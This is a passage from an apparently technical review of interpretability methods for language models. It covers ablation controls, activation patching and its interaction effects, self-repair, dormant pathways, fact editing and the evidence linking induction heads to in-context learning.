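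| Model | Lost after erasing the probe's subspace | Lost after erasing a random subspace of equal dimension |
|---|---|---|
| 14B reasoning model | 5.49% | 2.75% |
| 14B chat model | 33.77% | 6.23% |

Erasing the random subspace produces half of the drop caused by erasing the distance subspace in the reasoning model, and under a fifth of it in the chat model. The reasoning model's drops are only 10 and 20 problems out of 364, so the evidence there is weak. Erasing the depth direction along with the distance subspace reduced the number of problems solved by only 16, less than erasing the distance subspace alone did.

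Dawes and colleagues used stricter controls in their main experiment, in which models found paths through small trees. They also erased principal components, the directions along which the activations varied most. Erasing six principal components of the model's written reasoning reduced accuracy about as much as erasing the probes' six dimensions, and erasing six components taken from the tree labels reduced it more. These controls may be too strict, because the components probably contain information about the tree. The probes worked within ten such components. A fairer control would erase random six-dimensional subspaces inside the same ten, which would remove similar amounts of variance.

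Counting only problems that a model first got right can also exaggerate the damage from an ablation, because any changed answer then counts as a loss. On another benchmark, Dawes and colleagues asked a model for the common ancestor of two nodes in a tree. Erasing the probes' subspace made 16 of 33 correct answers wrong but also corrected 16 wrong ones, so overall accuracy didn't change.

### A control at the wrong depth

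Henry also wanted to know which layer to ablate. A concept's direction turns across a range of layers, and Henry proposed ablating just after it settles, at what the paper calls the handoff layer. To check that this layer didn't matter only because it was late in the network, Henry compared it with another layer at a similar depth.

In the original comparison, the handoff and control ablations differed in number and depth. A concept usually settles more than once, and Henry ablated all of its handoff layers, 2.57 on average, but only one control layer. That control layer matched the shallowest handoff and was on average 36% of the way through the network, while the deepest handoff was at 96%. Henry measured separation at the final layer, so the later ablations left the network little opportunity to rebuild the concept.

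| Control | Handoff layers did better | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, matched to the shallowest handoff | 361 of 382 pairs (94.5%) | +41.9 points |
| One depth-matched layer for each handoff | 263 of 493 pairs (53.3%) | −5.7 points |

The advantage disappeared when Henry matched the number and depth of the sites, and he withdrew the claim. The average is negative mostly because of two GPT-2 models in which the ablation tended to increase the separation, and without them the average is +1.9 points. The corrected control is also imperfect. The last handoff often has no later layer to compare with, so in those cases Henry had to use a layer where the direction was still settling. The finding that concept directions matter more than random ones still holds because it doesn't depend on which layer is best.

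### One draw or many

Results can vary widely from one random control to another. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, tested 12 sets of 100 heads in a model that answers questions about pictures. Each set contained the heads that scored highest on one measure of attention to the relevant part of an image. In one test, they forced the heads to attend to a chosen picture in a grid of four and measured how far this shifted the model's answer towards that picture.

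The 12 sets of selected heads scored between −0.30 and 0.17, while single layer-matched random sets scored between −0.34 and 0.84. A researcher who drew only one random set could therefore have concluded that the selected heads were far better or far worse than random. Kadir and Sonntag report that two earlier studies had drawn only one. When each of the 12 sets was compared with 20 random sets, none clearly differed from them.

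The number of draws also limits how small a p-value can be. In a second test, Kadir and Sonntag stopped each set of heads from attending to the image at all. With 20 random sets, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. Correcting for the 12 sets tested multiplies it by 12, to 0.57, so no set could have reached significance, however much damage it did. For the two most damaging sets, they drew 250 controls. Both did more damage than every control, which gives a p-value of 1/251, or 0.048 after correction.

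Averages over a few draws can mislead too. In *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) removed whole layers from Qwen3.5-0.8B, a hybrid model with six ordinary attention layers among 18 linear attention layers, which need less compute. Perplexity, in the table below, is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

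| Condition | Average accuracy on five benchmarks | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 0.476 | 7.6 |
| Six attention layers removed | 0.210 | 625 |
| Six random layers removed | 0.206 | 41,154 |

Accuracy doesn't distinguish the two removals, because both leave the model close to guessing or at zero on most of the benchmarks. Removing the attention layers gives a perplexity of 625, which is worse than the average of about 350 for four of the five random draws. The fifth draw happened to include the model's first layer and gave a perplexity of 204,370. Including it in the average makes removing the attention layers look about 66 times less harmful than removing random ones.

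The control matched the number of layers removed but not their position. The first layer uses linear attention, so removing the attention layers always leaves it in place, while removing six of the 24 layers at random will include it a quarter of the time. Borobia and colleagues explain the outlier and urge caution, yet still present the ratio as a sign of redundancy, when it mostly shows that the model needs its first layer.

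### A head and the block beside it

In *Reading Without a Reader*, Saldaña Ulloa (2026) removed the strongest induction head from several small models and tested whether they could still continue a repeated sequence. In three models, removing this head did more damage than removing any one of 24 random heads, giving a p-value of 0.04, the smallest possible with 24 draws. The effect was weak or not significant in the GPT-2 family.

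Removing the MLP block in the same layer lowered the copying score at least as much as removing the head. In Pythia-70M the score fell by 2.16 without the MLP block and by 1.41 without the head. The MLP block isn't a matched control for a head, since it has about 16 times as many weights in that model, but the comparison still rules out the stronger claim that copying depends on attention and not on the rest of the layer. Saldaña Ulloa concludes only that induction heads contribute to copying, and the comparison with other heads supports that.

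### Groups of heads that are active together

Heads that are often active on the same inputs may be working together, or they may only be responding to the same thing. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (Xu, 2026) used matched ablations to distinguish these cases. For each of 2,000 examples, Xu recorded whether each head's attention was more concentrated than usual, then used a clustering program to group heads that tended to concentrate together. Xu then zeroed one group and compared the damage with that from zeroing five random groups of the same size.

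OLMo 1B and Pythia 1B are ordinary (dense) models. OLMoE-1B-7B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many alternative MLP blocks. A positive change in loss means worse predictions.

| Model and text | Heads in the group | Change in loss | Average for random groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B, artificial | 5 | +1.85 | +0.60 |
| Pythia 1B, artificial | 25 | +2.69 | +1.47 |
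| OLMo 1B, natural | 10 | +1.44 | −0.12 |
| Pythia 1B, natural | 9 | +0.05 | −0.24 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B, natural | 22 | −0.65 | −0.08 |

In OLMoE, clustering found no structure in natural text until Xu sorted the examples by how the router had handled them. In one batch of 637 examples, the clusters matched known types of head better than they did in any of ten random sortings. Yet removing the heads improved the model's predictions, and improved them even more on examples outside the batch. Xu concludes that clustering can suggest a possible circuit, but that confirming it requires an ablation.

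The conclusion is reasonable, but the four passes are weaker evidence than they appear. Five random groups can't give a p-value below 1/6, so Xu relies on how many standard deviations separate a group from its controls. For OLMo, the separation was 36 standard deviations on natural text and 1.8 on artificial text, even though the damage was greater on artificial text, because the random groups varied less on natural text. The random groups also came from any layer, while the candidate group was in the first two, so part of the gap between them may reflect the importance of early layers.

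OLMo got only 1% of the artificial text examples right before any ablation, so it had almost no copying ability to lose. Removing the group raised its loss to 11.3, which is worse than the loss of about 10.8 it would get by giving every token in its vocabulary the same probability.

Xu prefers to judge damage by the right token's logit, which fell by 3.00 for Pythia on natural text while the loss barely changed. But a model's probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so if every logit falls by 3, the predictions stay the same. The drop in Pythia's accuracy from 27.9% to 21.1% is better evidence that the group matters. The right token's logit also fell in OLMoE, by 1.52 on the batch of 637, which the paper's own rules would count as damage, so the failure in OLMoE is clear in the loss but not in every measure.

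Xu also applied the test to training checkpoints, which makes it relevant to diagnostics that rise along with an ability. At step 512, the heads in Pythia 1B that specialise in the previous token already attended to it 74 times as strongly as to a random position, but removing them did no harm. In OLMo at step 1,000, heads that would later attend to the first token did not yet do so, but removing them reduced accuracy far more than removing random heads did. An attention pattern can therefore form before or after the model starts to depend on its heads. We don't know what the OLMo heads were doing at step 1,000, and it may differ from what they did later.

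### When a matched control misleads

Random heads are an easy comparison to beat if most heads do little on the task. In Huang's experiment, ablating a random set did an average of 0.029 nats of damage per head, so almost any head that did something would have stood out. Kadir and Sonntag made the comparison harder by adding controls chosen to do damage when ablated, including whole layers, random sets of up to 400 heads, and heads that attend strongly to text. In the test that blocked attention to the image, these controls scored at most 0.025, while the set they were compared with scored 0.125. Outscoring these controls is better evidence that the set has a specific role than outscoring heads that do little on the task.

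The opposite problem arises when some control heads do the same job as the candidates. In a hypothetical layer of 12 heads, six copy words and six do nothing on the task, and a researcher has selected three of the copiers. Random sets of three from the other nine heads will contain one copier on average. If the effects of removing heads add up, removing a random set will do a third as much damage on average as removing the candidates, so the candidates will look less important than they are. If any three copiers are enough for the task, removing the selected three will do no more harm than removing a random three, even though the task requires copying.

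Kadir and Sonntag may have run into this problem when they forced heads to attend to one picture. On a set of pointing tasks, layer-matched random heads had 73% of the effect of the selected heads. The selected heads evidently can steer the model's answer, but so can many others. If random heads do as well as the selected ones, that is therefore evidence against the selected heads being special, but not against their having an effect.

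A control ablation may also do nothing, in which case outperforming it is weak evidence. *From Behavior to Mechanism* checked for this in two sets of 50 responses. Ablating its fitted direction cut the number of derails from 21 to 9 in one set and from 23 to 5 in the other. Ablating a random direction left 19 and 23 derails, but it clearly affected the output, changing the wording of 42 and 44 responses. It may still have been the milder intervention, because ablating the fitted direction changed every response.

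Matching can also go too far. The head in *Borrowed Geometry* lost most of its apparent importance when the controls had output matrices of similar norm. Perhaps the head was never special, and ablating any head with such a strong output would have done similar damage. But the strong output may be how the head performs its function, in which case matching the controls on it removes part of the effect they were supposed to measure. Comparing damage can't show which properties belong to the proposed mechanism and which are incidental, so researchers have to decide that before they choose a control.

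## Whether patching shows the network's normal route

A matched control can show that an effect belongs to a particular component, but not that the network relies on the component in the same way when nobody intervenes. Activation patching combines values from two inputs in one run, so the rest of the network responds to a combination that may never otherwise occur. The output may change through a route that is normally inactive, or stay the same because such a route has replaced the one the patch cut.

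### Either component or both

Restoring a component and corrupting it can give opposite results, as in the earlier example of a component with two inputs. Suppose components A and B each have the value 1 on a clean prompt and 0 on a corrupted one. In one network, the logit difference is 4 if at least one component is 1, and 0 otherwise. In another, it is 4 only if both are 1, and 0 otherwise.

| | Either suffices | Needs both |
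|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 4 | 4 |
| Corrupted run | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted run with A restored | 4 | 0 |
| Clean run with A corrupted | 4 | 0 |
| **Effect of restoring A** | **4** | **0** |
| **Effect of corrupting A** | **0** | **4** |
| Effect of corrupting A and B together | 4 | 4 |

The separate effects of corrupting A and B don't add up to the joint effect. They sum to 0 in the first network and 8 in the second, while corrupting both components causes a drop of 4 in each network.

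Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, give the gap between restoring and corrupting a name and a formula. Let $Y(a)$ be the score in the clean run, $Y(a')$ the score in the corrupted run, and $M$ the patched component. Restoring $M$ measures its pure indirect effect (PIE). Corrupting it measures its natural indirect effect (NIE), which also includes an interaction:

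$$\text{NIE} = \text{PIE} + \text{INT}, \qquad \text{INT} = Y(a) - Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a, M(a')) + Y(a').$$

The two middle terms are the scores with $M$ restored and with $M$ corrupted. The interaction measures how much $M$'s effect depends on whether the rest of the network is in its clean state. It is $4 - 4 - 4 + 0 = -4$ in the first network and $4 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 4$ in the second.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues write that this interaction has been present in every patching study, but their own proof shows that restoring a component leaves it out. The label also depends on convention, since Judea Pearl's original definition of the natural indirect effect matches what they call the pure indirect effect. The two experiments measure different quantities whichever name is used.

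They also prove a limit on the size of the interaction:

$$|\text{INT}| \le \lVert \delta_M \rVert \, \lVert \delta_B \rVert \, \max \lVert \nabla^2 \Psi \rVert.$$

Here $\delta_M$ is how far changing the prompt moves the component, $\delta_B$ is how far it moves everything that bypasses the component, and the last factor is the greatest curvature of the function $\Psi$ that turns the residual stream into the score. For example, if the score in the second network is $4AB$ and a milder corruption lowers A and B only to 0.5, the four runs score 4, 2, 2 and 1, and the interaction falls from 4 to 1.

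Real models follow this pattern. Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked the heads of GPT-2 small by each effect. The two rankings correlated at 0.996 on a grammar task whose prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural. On a name-choosing task, the correlation was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names and 0.509 when it used three different names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation for the three-name version was only 0.15.

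The table shows some heads from the name circuit in GPT-2 small. Layers and heads are numbered from 0, and the corrupted run uses the three-name prompt.

| Head | Role | Effect of restoring | Effect of corrupting | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 9, head 9 | Copies the right name | 2.575 | 0.294 | −2.281 |
| Layer 9, head 6 | Copies the right name | 1.085 | −0.473 | −1.558 |
| Layer 5, head 5 | Induction head | 0.020 | 1.082 | 1.062 |
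| Layer 3, head 0 | Detects a repeated name | 0.000 | 0.544 | 0.544 |
| Layer 10, head 7 | Favours the wrong name | −1.614 | −1.249 | 0.365 |

Head 6 in layer 9 ranks 2nd of the 144 heads by the effect of restoring it and 142nd by the effect of corrupting it. Restoring the induction head alone has almost no effect, because its contribution depends on other heads that are active only on the clean prompt.

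Some further interactions appear only when a researcher patches several heads together. Ablating the circuit's 26 heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The effect was smaller because ablating the other 118 heads, which lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already ablated.

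A head's interaction also doesn't show which other heads it interacts with. Four of the circuit's backup heads behave much like the name movers and have negative interactions, but three of them don't take over when the name movers are removed, and their effects stay about the same. Another backup head has an interaction of only −0.07, yet its effect rises from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers are removed.

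Vaidvanathan and colleagues advise researchers to measure and report the interaction rather than try to eliminate it. Ranking heads by the pure effect would drop eight of the nine heads that detect and track the repeated name, because they work almost entirely through interactions. A large interaction also indicates that a head's importance depends on the choice of prompts. Only a search through combinations of components is guaranteed to account for every interaction, but this is infeasible in a large model. Vaidvanathan and colleagues therefore propose using the measured interactions to choose which combinations to test.

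That seems sensible, but their interpretation of the signs is based on one circuit, whose groups of heads were already known. The averages also hide much variation between prompts. For 22 of the 26 heads, the effect of restoring the head varied by more than its average size.

### Self-repair

In the first toy network, A and B are both active on a clean prompt. Corrupting A would also have no effect if B were a backup that switched on only when A failed. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) describes such a case with a function. A component $x$ normally equals the input $u$, and the output is $x + f$, where $f$ is 0 if $x = u$ and $u$ otherwise. If $u$ is 4, the intact network outputs $4 + 0$. Ablating $x$ by setting it to 0 changes this to $0 + 4$, so the output stays the same even though $x$ normally supplies all of it.

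McGrath and colleagues looked for this behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla language model, using 1,209 prompts about facts. They compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the logit of the most likely token. The total effect is how much that logit falls when they ablate the layer and let later layers respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because an ablation can also damage later layers.

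In the main examples in "The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations", ablating one attention layer caused a later one to contribute more, which the paper calls the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the most likely token, lowered it less after the ablation. At the middle layers, where these two responses were strongest, together they made up for about 70% of the drop in that logit. At layer 23 of 32, the size of the direct effect accounted for 92% of the variation in the compensation. This means the compensation was highly predictable, but not that it restored 92% of the loss.

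The weaker MLP response differs from a backup. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give an example in which an early component adds $x$ to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting $0.7x$. Ablating the first removes both contributions, so the logit falls by $0.3x$. This drop is $0.7x$ smaller than the first component's direct effect, which looks like repair even though no other component has taken over its function. Here the ablation correctly measures the component's net contribution, and the direct effect overstates it.

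Rushing and Nanda found self-repair for individual heads on ordinary text in several model families. They define it as the change in the correct token's logit when a head is removed, minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. The amount varied greatly between tokens and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution.

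Some of this compensation comes from LayerNorm, a step that divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream. The new factor $S'$ is then smaller, which magnifies everything that remains:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the right token's logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The logit changes by $0.30 - 0.51 = -0.21$. A 2% change of scale therefore hides more than half of the head's contribution, even if every other component writes exactly what it wrote before. Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat this as a rough figure. They advise researchers to avoid zero ablation, which changes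 the stream's length most, and to freeze LayerNorm or use path patching.

Self-repair threatens some earlier claims more than others. Rushing and Nanda argue that partial repair will seldom change which components belong in a circuit, because a few components usually matter far more than the rest. Self-repair matters more for borderline components and for narrow tasks, where repair can be complete. They also observe informally that induction heads don't seem to be repaired.

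The cause is unsettled. The researchers who found the name circuit suspected dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network, but the Chinchilla model was trained without it. More recent work points to a process that also operates in ordinary runs. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote. The contributions of neighbouring layers had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. Changing the strength of one layer's contribution changed the next layer's correction roughly in proportion.

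Ablating a layer in these models should therefore also remove the correction that follows it, so some apparent repair may be ordinary regulation. This can't be the whole explanation, because researchers first observed backup heads in GPT-2, which doesn't show the pattern.

### Dormant pathways

Self-repair can hide a route the network uses. Patching can also make an unused route look important, particularly when a researcher patches only one direction of a component's activations. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that copies its input. The network turns $x$ into three hidden values, $(x, 0, x)$, then multiplies them by 0, 2 and 1 respectively and adds the results to get its output. The table shows what happens when a researcher runs the network on 1 and patches in values from a run on 5.

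| Patch | Hidden values | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| All three values | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First value | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second value | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third value | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Suppose one value inside a network varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, and another affects the output but is always 0. Makelov and colleagues call the second value dormant. Patching along a direction that combines the two uses the variation in the first to change the second. The output then changes as the researcher hoped, but through a connection that the network doesn't normally use.

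Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 small. On the name task, one group of heads signals which position the repeated name occupies, and the name movers use that signal. The eighth layer's MLP lies between the two groups but contributes little to the task. The researchers used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output in the desired way. They compared a direction in this MLP with one in the residual stream just after it. The percentages measure how far each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. Above 100%, the model on average prefers the wrong name.

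| Patch | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part of the direction that later weights read | 13.5% | 127.5% |

The MLP compresses 3,072 internal values into 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its internal activations can't affect its output. Removing the trained direction's component in those dimensions eliminated most of its effect. (For the residual stream, the last row uses the part of the direction that the name movers read.) The researchers still found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, so finding one is weak evidence about what the MLP learned.

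Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard such directions as real facts about how a network distributes information. They also argue that the test would reject good explanations. In the copying network, for example, the third value plainly carries the signal. Removing the part of its direction, $(0, 0, 1)$, that the output ignores leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching with this vector raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, 20% of the original effect.

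That figure depends on leaving the remaining vector at its reduced length. Patching along a direction ordinarily uses a vector of length 1. If we rescale this one to that length, the output rises to 5 and the third value passes the test, but so does the supposedly illusory direction. The output depends only on the direction $(0, 2, 1)$, and removing the components that don't affect the output reduces both candidates to that direction. The test therefore can't distinguish them in a network this small, so the example doesn't settle the dispute. Makelov and colleagues note that rotating the hidden values would exchange the roles of the two directions.

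The objection to the GPT-2 result is stronger. The MLP direction changed the model's answer on only 4.2% of sentences, which Wu and colleagues interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. The percentages in the table can be large even when the model's answer doesn't change. If the probability of the right name fell from 0.505 to 0.5025, the model's preference for that name would fall by about 50%, but its answer would stay the same. Makelov and colleagues reply that circuits often combine several components, and that three shifts of this size would change the answer.

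The two sides hardly disagree about the MLP itself. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they reached 4% accuracy in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream, and concluded that the MLP carries hardly any information about the names' positions. The −8% from patching the whole MLP is the most informative result about the normal route. It would be misleading only if the MLP contained two strong signals that cancelled each other, which Makelov and colleagues consider possible but unlikely.

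The debate is now about the training objective. In the copying network, patching the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ raises the output by 4, patching the third value raises it by 4, and patching the remaining perpendicular direction, $(1, -1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, lowers it by 4. These effects sum to 4, the effect of patching the whole state. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proves that effects add up this way in any network, to a first approximation. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole state only if patching the rest of the state moves the output in the opposite direction.

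The usual objective rewards larger effects, so training tends to find such directions. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a direction trained on film reviews changed the answer three times as much as replacing the entire input did. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained directions to match the effect of replacing the entire input, most of the excess disappeared. They conclude that a larger effect from a trained direction isn't stronger evidence, and they use the effect of patching the whole state as the reference. By that standard, even the effect of the residual-stream direction in the table is somewhat inflated, at 140.7% against 123.6% for the whole state.

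### Locating a fact and editing it

Kevin Meng and colleagues used causal tracing, a form of patching, to find important MLP layers, then edited facts by altering one layer's weights, a method called ROME. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Peter Hase and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the layers where tracing locates a fact are the best ones to edit, and found that tracing did not predict the best layer. Edits could succeed in layers where tracing did not indicate that the fact was stored. A successful edit at the layer tracing suggests is therefore weak support for the tracing result, because an edit elsewhere might have worked as well.

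Makelov and colleagues offer an explanation. ROME adds a simple matrix, $ab^\top$, to the weights that produce an MLP's output. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, they could closely imitate this edit by intervening along one direction of the MLP's activations. The imitation stopped working when they removed the part of the direction that the output weights ignore. An edit can thus succeed by opening a dormant pathway, whether or not the layer held the fact. This is not a problem when the goal is to change the model, but it means that the edit's success doesn't show where the fact was stored.

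The measurements answer different questions:

| Measurement | Question |
|---|---|
| Causal tracing | Which activations can bring the fact back after noise has hidden the subject? |
| Corrupting an activation | Which activations does the answer need while the rest of the network is intact? |
| Direct effect in an ordinary run | How much does this component add to the answer's logit? |
| Editing weights | Where can a permanent change produce a different answer? |

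Tanyel and Ayvaz note that researchers still use patching results to guide editing and steering. It is safer to try the edit at several layers and compare the results, including the effects on related facts that should also change.

### Activations that no input produces

Self-repair and dormant pathways both suggest that a patch may put the network in a state it was never trained to handle. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025), Satchel Grant and colleagues measured how far interventions move activations from normal, using the earth mover's distance, the least movement needed to turn one cloud of points into another. For three common methods (patching along the difference between two averages, sparse autoencoders, and distributed alignment search), patched activations were farther from natural ones than two natural samples were from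 each other, even when the patched network behaved as intended.

A researcher can't tell from the distance alone whether a patch is misleading. In the copying network, the first and third values are always equal and the second is always 0, so no input can produce $(3, 2, 1)$ or $(1, 0, 5)$. Yet patching in $(1, 0, 5)$ identifies the normal route, because its only unnatural feature is the mismatch between the first and third values, which doesn't affect the output. The patch $(3, 2, 1)$ is misleading because its second value is 2 instead of 0, and the output depends on that value. A researcher therefore needs to check whether later layers respond to the unnatural part of the patched activation.

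### The metric and the corrupted prompt

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* showed in 2023 that the choice of metric and the method of corrupting a prompt can change which components appear to matter. For example, the same patch of the disputed MLP direction scores 46.7% on a metric that detects partial contributions and 4.2% on one that detects only a changed answer.

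In the name task, a corrupted prompt that swaps the two names still repeats one of them, so the heads that detect repetition change little. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that all four induction heads then fall outside the top 26 when ranked by the effect of corrupting them. If the corrupted prompt contains three different names, one of these heads ranks second. Both rankings are correct, but the swap finds heads that carry the names' order, while using three different names also finds heads that detect repetition.

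Whole circuits have the same problem. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found that scores for how well a circuit reproduces the full model were highly sensitive to apparently minor changes in the ablation method. They conclude that the ablation helps to define the task a circuit must perform. Interactions are one possible explanation for this sensitivity, because each method leaves the rest of the network in a different state. A researcher can check for this by switching to a corrupted prompt that is more similar to the original. If the result changes, it probably depends on an interaction.

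Benchmarks with known circuits may understate the difficulty. Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured interactions in 129 small transformers compiled from written programs, and in 99 of them every interaction was practically zero.

### Patches that separate the explanations

Consider a researcher who claims that head A normally carries the answer, and who suspects that head B can replace it. No single patch can establish this, but a combination can:

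1. Restore A in the corrupted run and corrupt it in the clean run, using at least two kinds of corrupted prompt. The four scores for each kind give both effects and the interaction.
2. Corrupt A again while holding all later components and LayerNorm at their clean values. Comparing this with the ordinary corruption measures self-repair.
3. Corrupt A together with B, and with any other head whose output changed when A was corrupted.
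4. If the claim concerns one direction within A, also patch the whole of A, and patch only the part of the direction that later weights read. Be suspicious if the direction has a much larger effect than the whole head, or if its effect depends on the part that later weights ignore.
5. Repeat the patches on matched control heads and fresh prompts.

The toy networks show how the results would differ:

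| Test | A, with B as a backup | Either suffices | Needs both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of corrupting A | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Cost of corrupting A while B keeps its clean value | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Cost of corrupting A and B together | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B's activity in an ordinary run | None | Active | Active |

From the first row alone, A would seem irrelevant in two of the three networks. The second row identifies the network that normally relies on A and has B as a backup. But that test has a weakness, because it holds B inactive while A is missing, a combination the intact network would never produce. The test in the last row doesn't have this weakness, since the researcher only reads B's activity in an unaltered run.

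## Induction heads and in-context learning

Induction heads copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic saw these heads form just as models became much better at using their context, and proposed that the heads carry out most in-context learning in transformers of any size. Ablating an induction head in a trained model shows that the model depends on the head at that checkpoint, but Barez and colleagues note that this does not establish that an ability developed because the head formed.

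Other groups have since ablated induction heads in larger models, held parts of them fixed during training, added text designed to strengthen them, and trained models without rewarding copying. The results support part of the proposal and count against another part.

### One score for the head and one for the ability

To find induction heads, researchers give a model a list of $s$ random tokens, $r_1, \ldots, r_s$, and then the same list again. When the model reaches $r_i$ for the second time, an induction head should attend to $r_{i+1}$ in the first copy. The prefix-matching score of head $h$ is its average attention to those positions,

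$$\text{PM}(h) = \frac{1}{s-1}\sum_{i=1}^{s-1} A^{(h)}_{s+i,\;i+1},$$

where $A^{(h)}_{p,q}$ is the attention that the head gives to position $q$ from position $p$. On the sequence 7, 4, 9, 7, 4, the head should attend from the second 7 to the first 4, and from the second 4 to the 9. If it gives them 0.9 and 0.7 of its attention, it scores 0.8. The tokens are random so that a head can't succeed by relying on familiar word pairs.

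The score measures only where the head attends, which is half of what an induction head does. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) also requires the head to raise the logit of the token it attends to. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which traces induction heads to the training examples that promote them, found that a score based on attention alone identified those examples less well than one that included the head's output.

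The score is also weak evidence of how well a model uses its context. Saldaña Ulloa found that the best head in each of eight small models scored between 0.869 and 0.978, compared with about 0.011 for a random head. Models with higher scores tended to gain more from context, but with only eight models the correlation was not significant.

For the ability, Olsson and colleagues used what later papers call the token-loss difference. Let $L_t$ be a model's average loss on the token at position $t$, meaning the average of $-\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ over many texts. Then

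$$\text{TLD} = L_{50} - L_{500}.$$

If the loss is 2.9 nats at position 50 and 2.5 at position 500, the difference is 0.4, and the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position. The 2022 paper subtracts in the other order, so its scores are negative.

Most researchers measure in-context learning more narrowly, by showing a model a few worked examples, such as "hot: cold, big: small, fast:", and checking whether it answers "slow". Olsson and colleagues chose the token-loss difference because it doesn't depend on a choice of tasks, but acknowledged that it doesn't isolate specific behaviours. Much of the later disagreement comes from treating the two measures as equivalent.

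### The jump in 2022

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. In models with more than one layer, the token-loss difference rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training text, then stayed there. Over the same period, the prefix-matching scores of several heads rose sharply and the training loss showed a small bump. Ordinary one-layer models, which can't form induction heads, did not show this rise in token-loss difference.

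The models' predictions changed where an induction head would change them. On the opening of the first Harry Potter book, models became much better at completing "The Dursleys" when the name had appeared earlier. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs".

This evidence shows a diagnostic and an ability rising together, so it has the usual weaknesses of correlational evidence, several of which the paper lists. The larger models had only about 15 checkpoints each, so two changes could easily fall between the same two checkpoints. A third development might also have caused both changes. For example, the models may have learned at that point to combine heads in different layers, which would allow induction heads to form along with other mechanisms. Models trained on the same dataset also saw the same text in the same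 order, so the 34 runs are less independent than they look.

After the jump, a two-layer model and a model with 13 billion parameters had almost the same token-loss difference. Olsson and colleagues explain that large models gain most of their advantage over small ones within the first ten tokens, then improve by a similar amount to small models over the rest of the text. The result deserved more suspicion than it received, because large models are far better at learning from a few examples, and a score that doesn't separate them from tiny ones is probably not measuring that skill.

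### Moving the jump and removing the heads

To go beyond correlation, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture. An attention head decides where to look by comparing a vector for the current token, the query, with a vector for each earlier position, the key. In "flour, sugar, eggs, flour", the key at "sugar" has to record that "flour" came before it. Normally a head in an earlier layer supplies this information, which is why induction takes two layers. The researchers let each head mix neighbouring keys instead:

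$$k'_j = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \big(1-\sigma(\alpha)\big)\,k_{j-1},$$

where $\sigma(\alpha)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the head learns. With this change, one-layer models made the jump and two-layer models made it earlier. The heads and the token-loss difference moved together.

The experiment intervenes on training, but it affects more than induction, because mixed keys give every head access to the preceding token, which could help any mechanism that needs pairs of tokens. Olsson and colleagues conclude only that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large gain from context, and that larger models may have other mechanisms.

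They also performed more than 50,000 head ablations. In small models without MLP blocks, induction heads seemed to account for almost all of the token-loss difference from the start of the jump to the end of training. Ablating most other heads made the difference larger, because a damaged model predicts worse without context and so benefits more from it. A rise in the token-loss difference is therefore not always an improvement.

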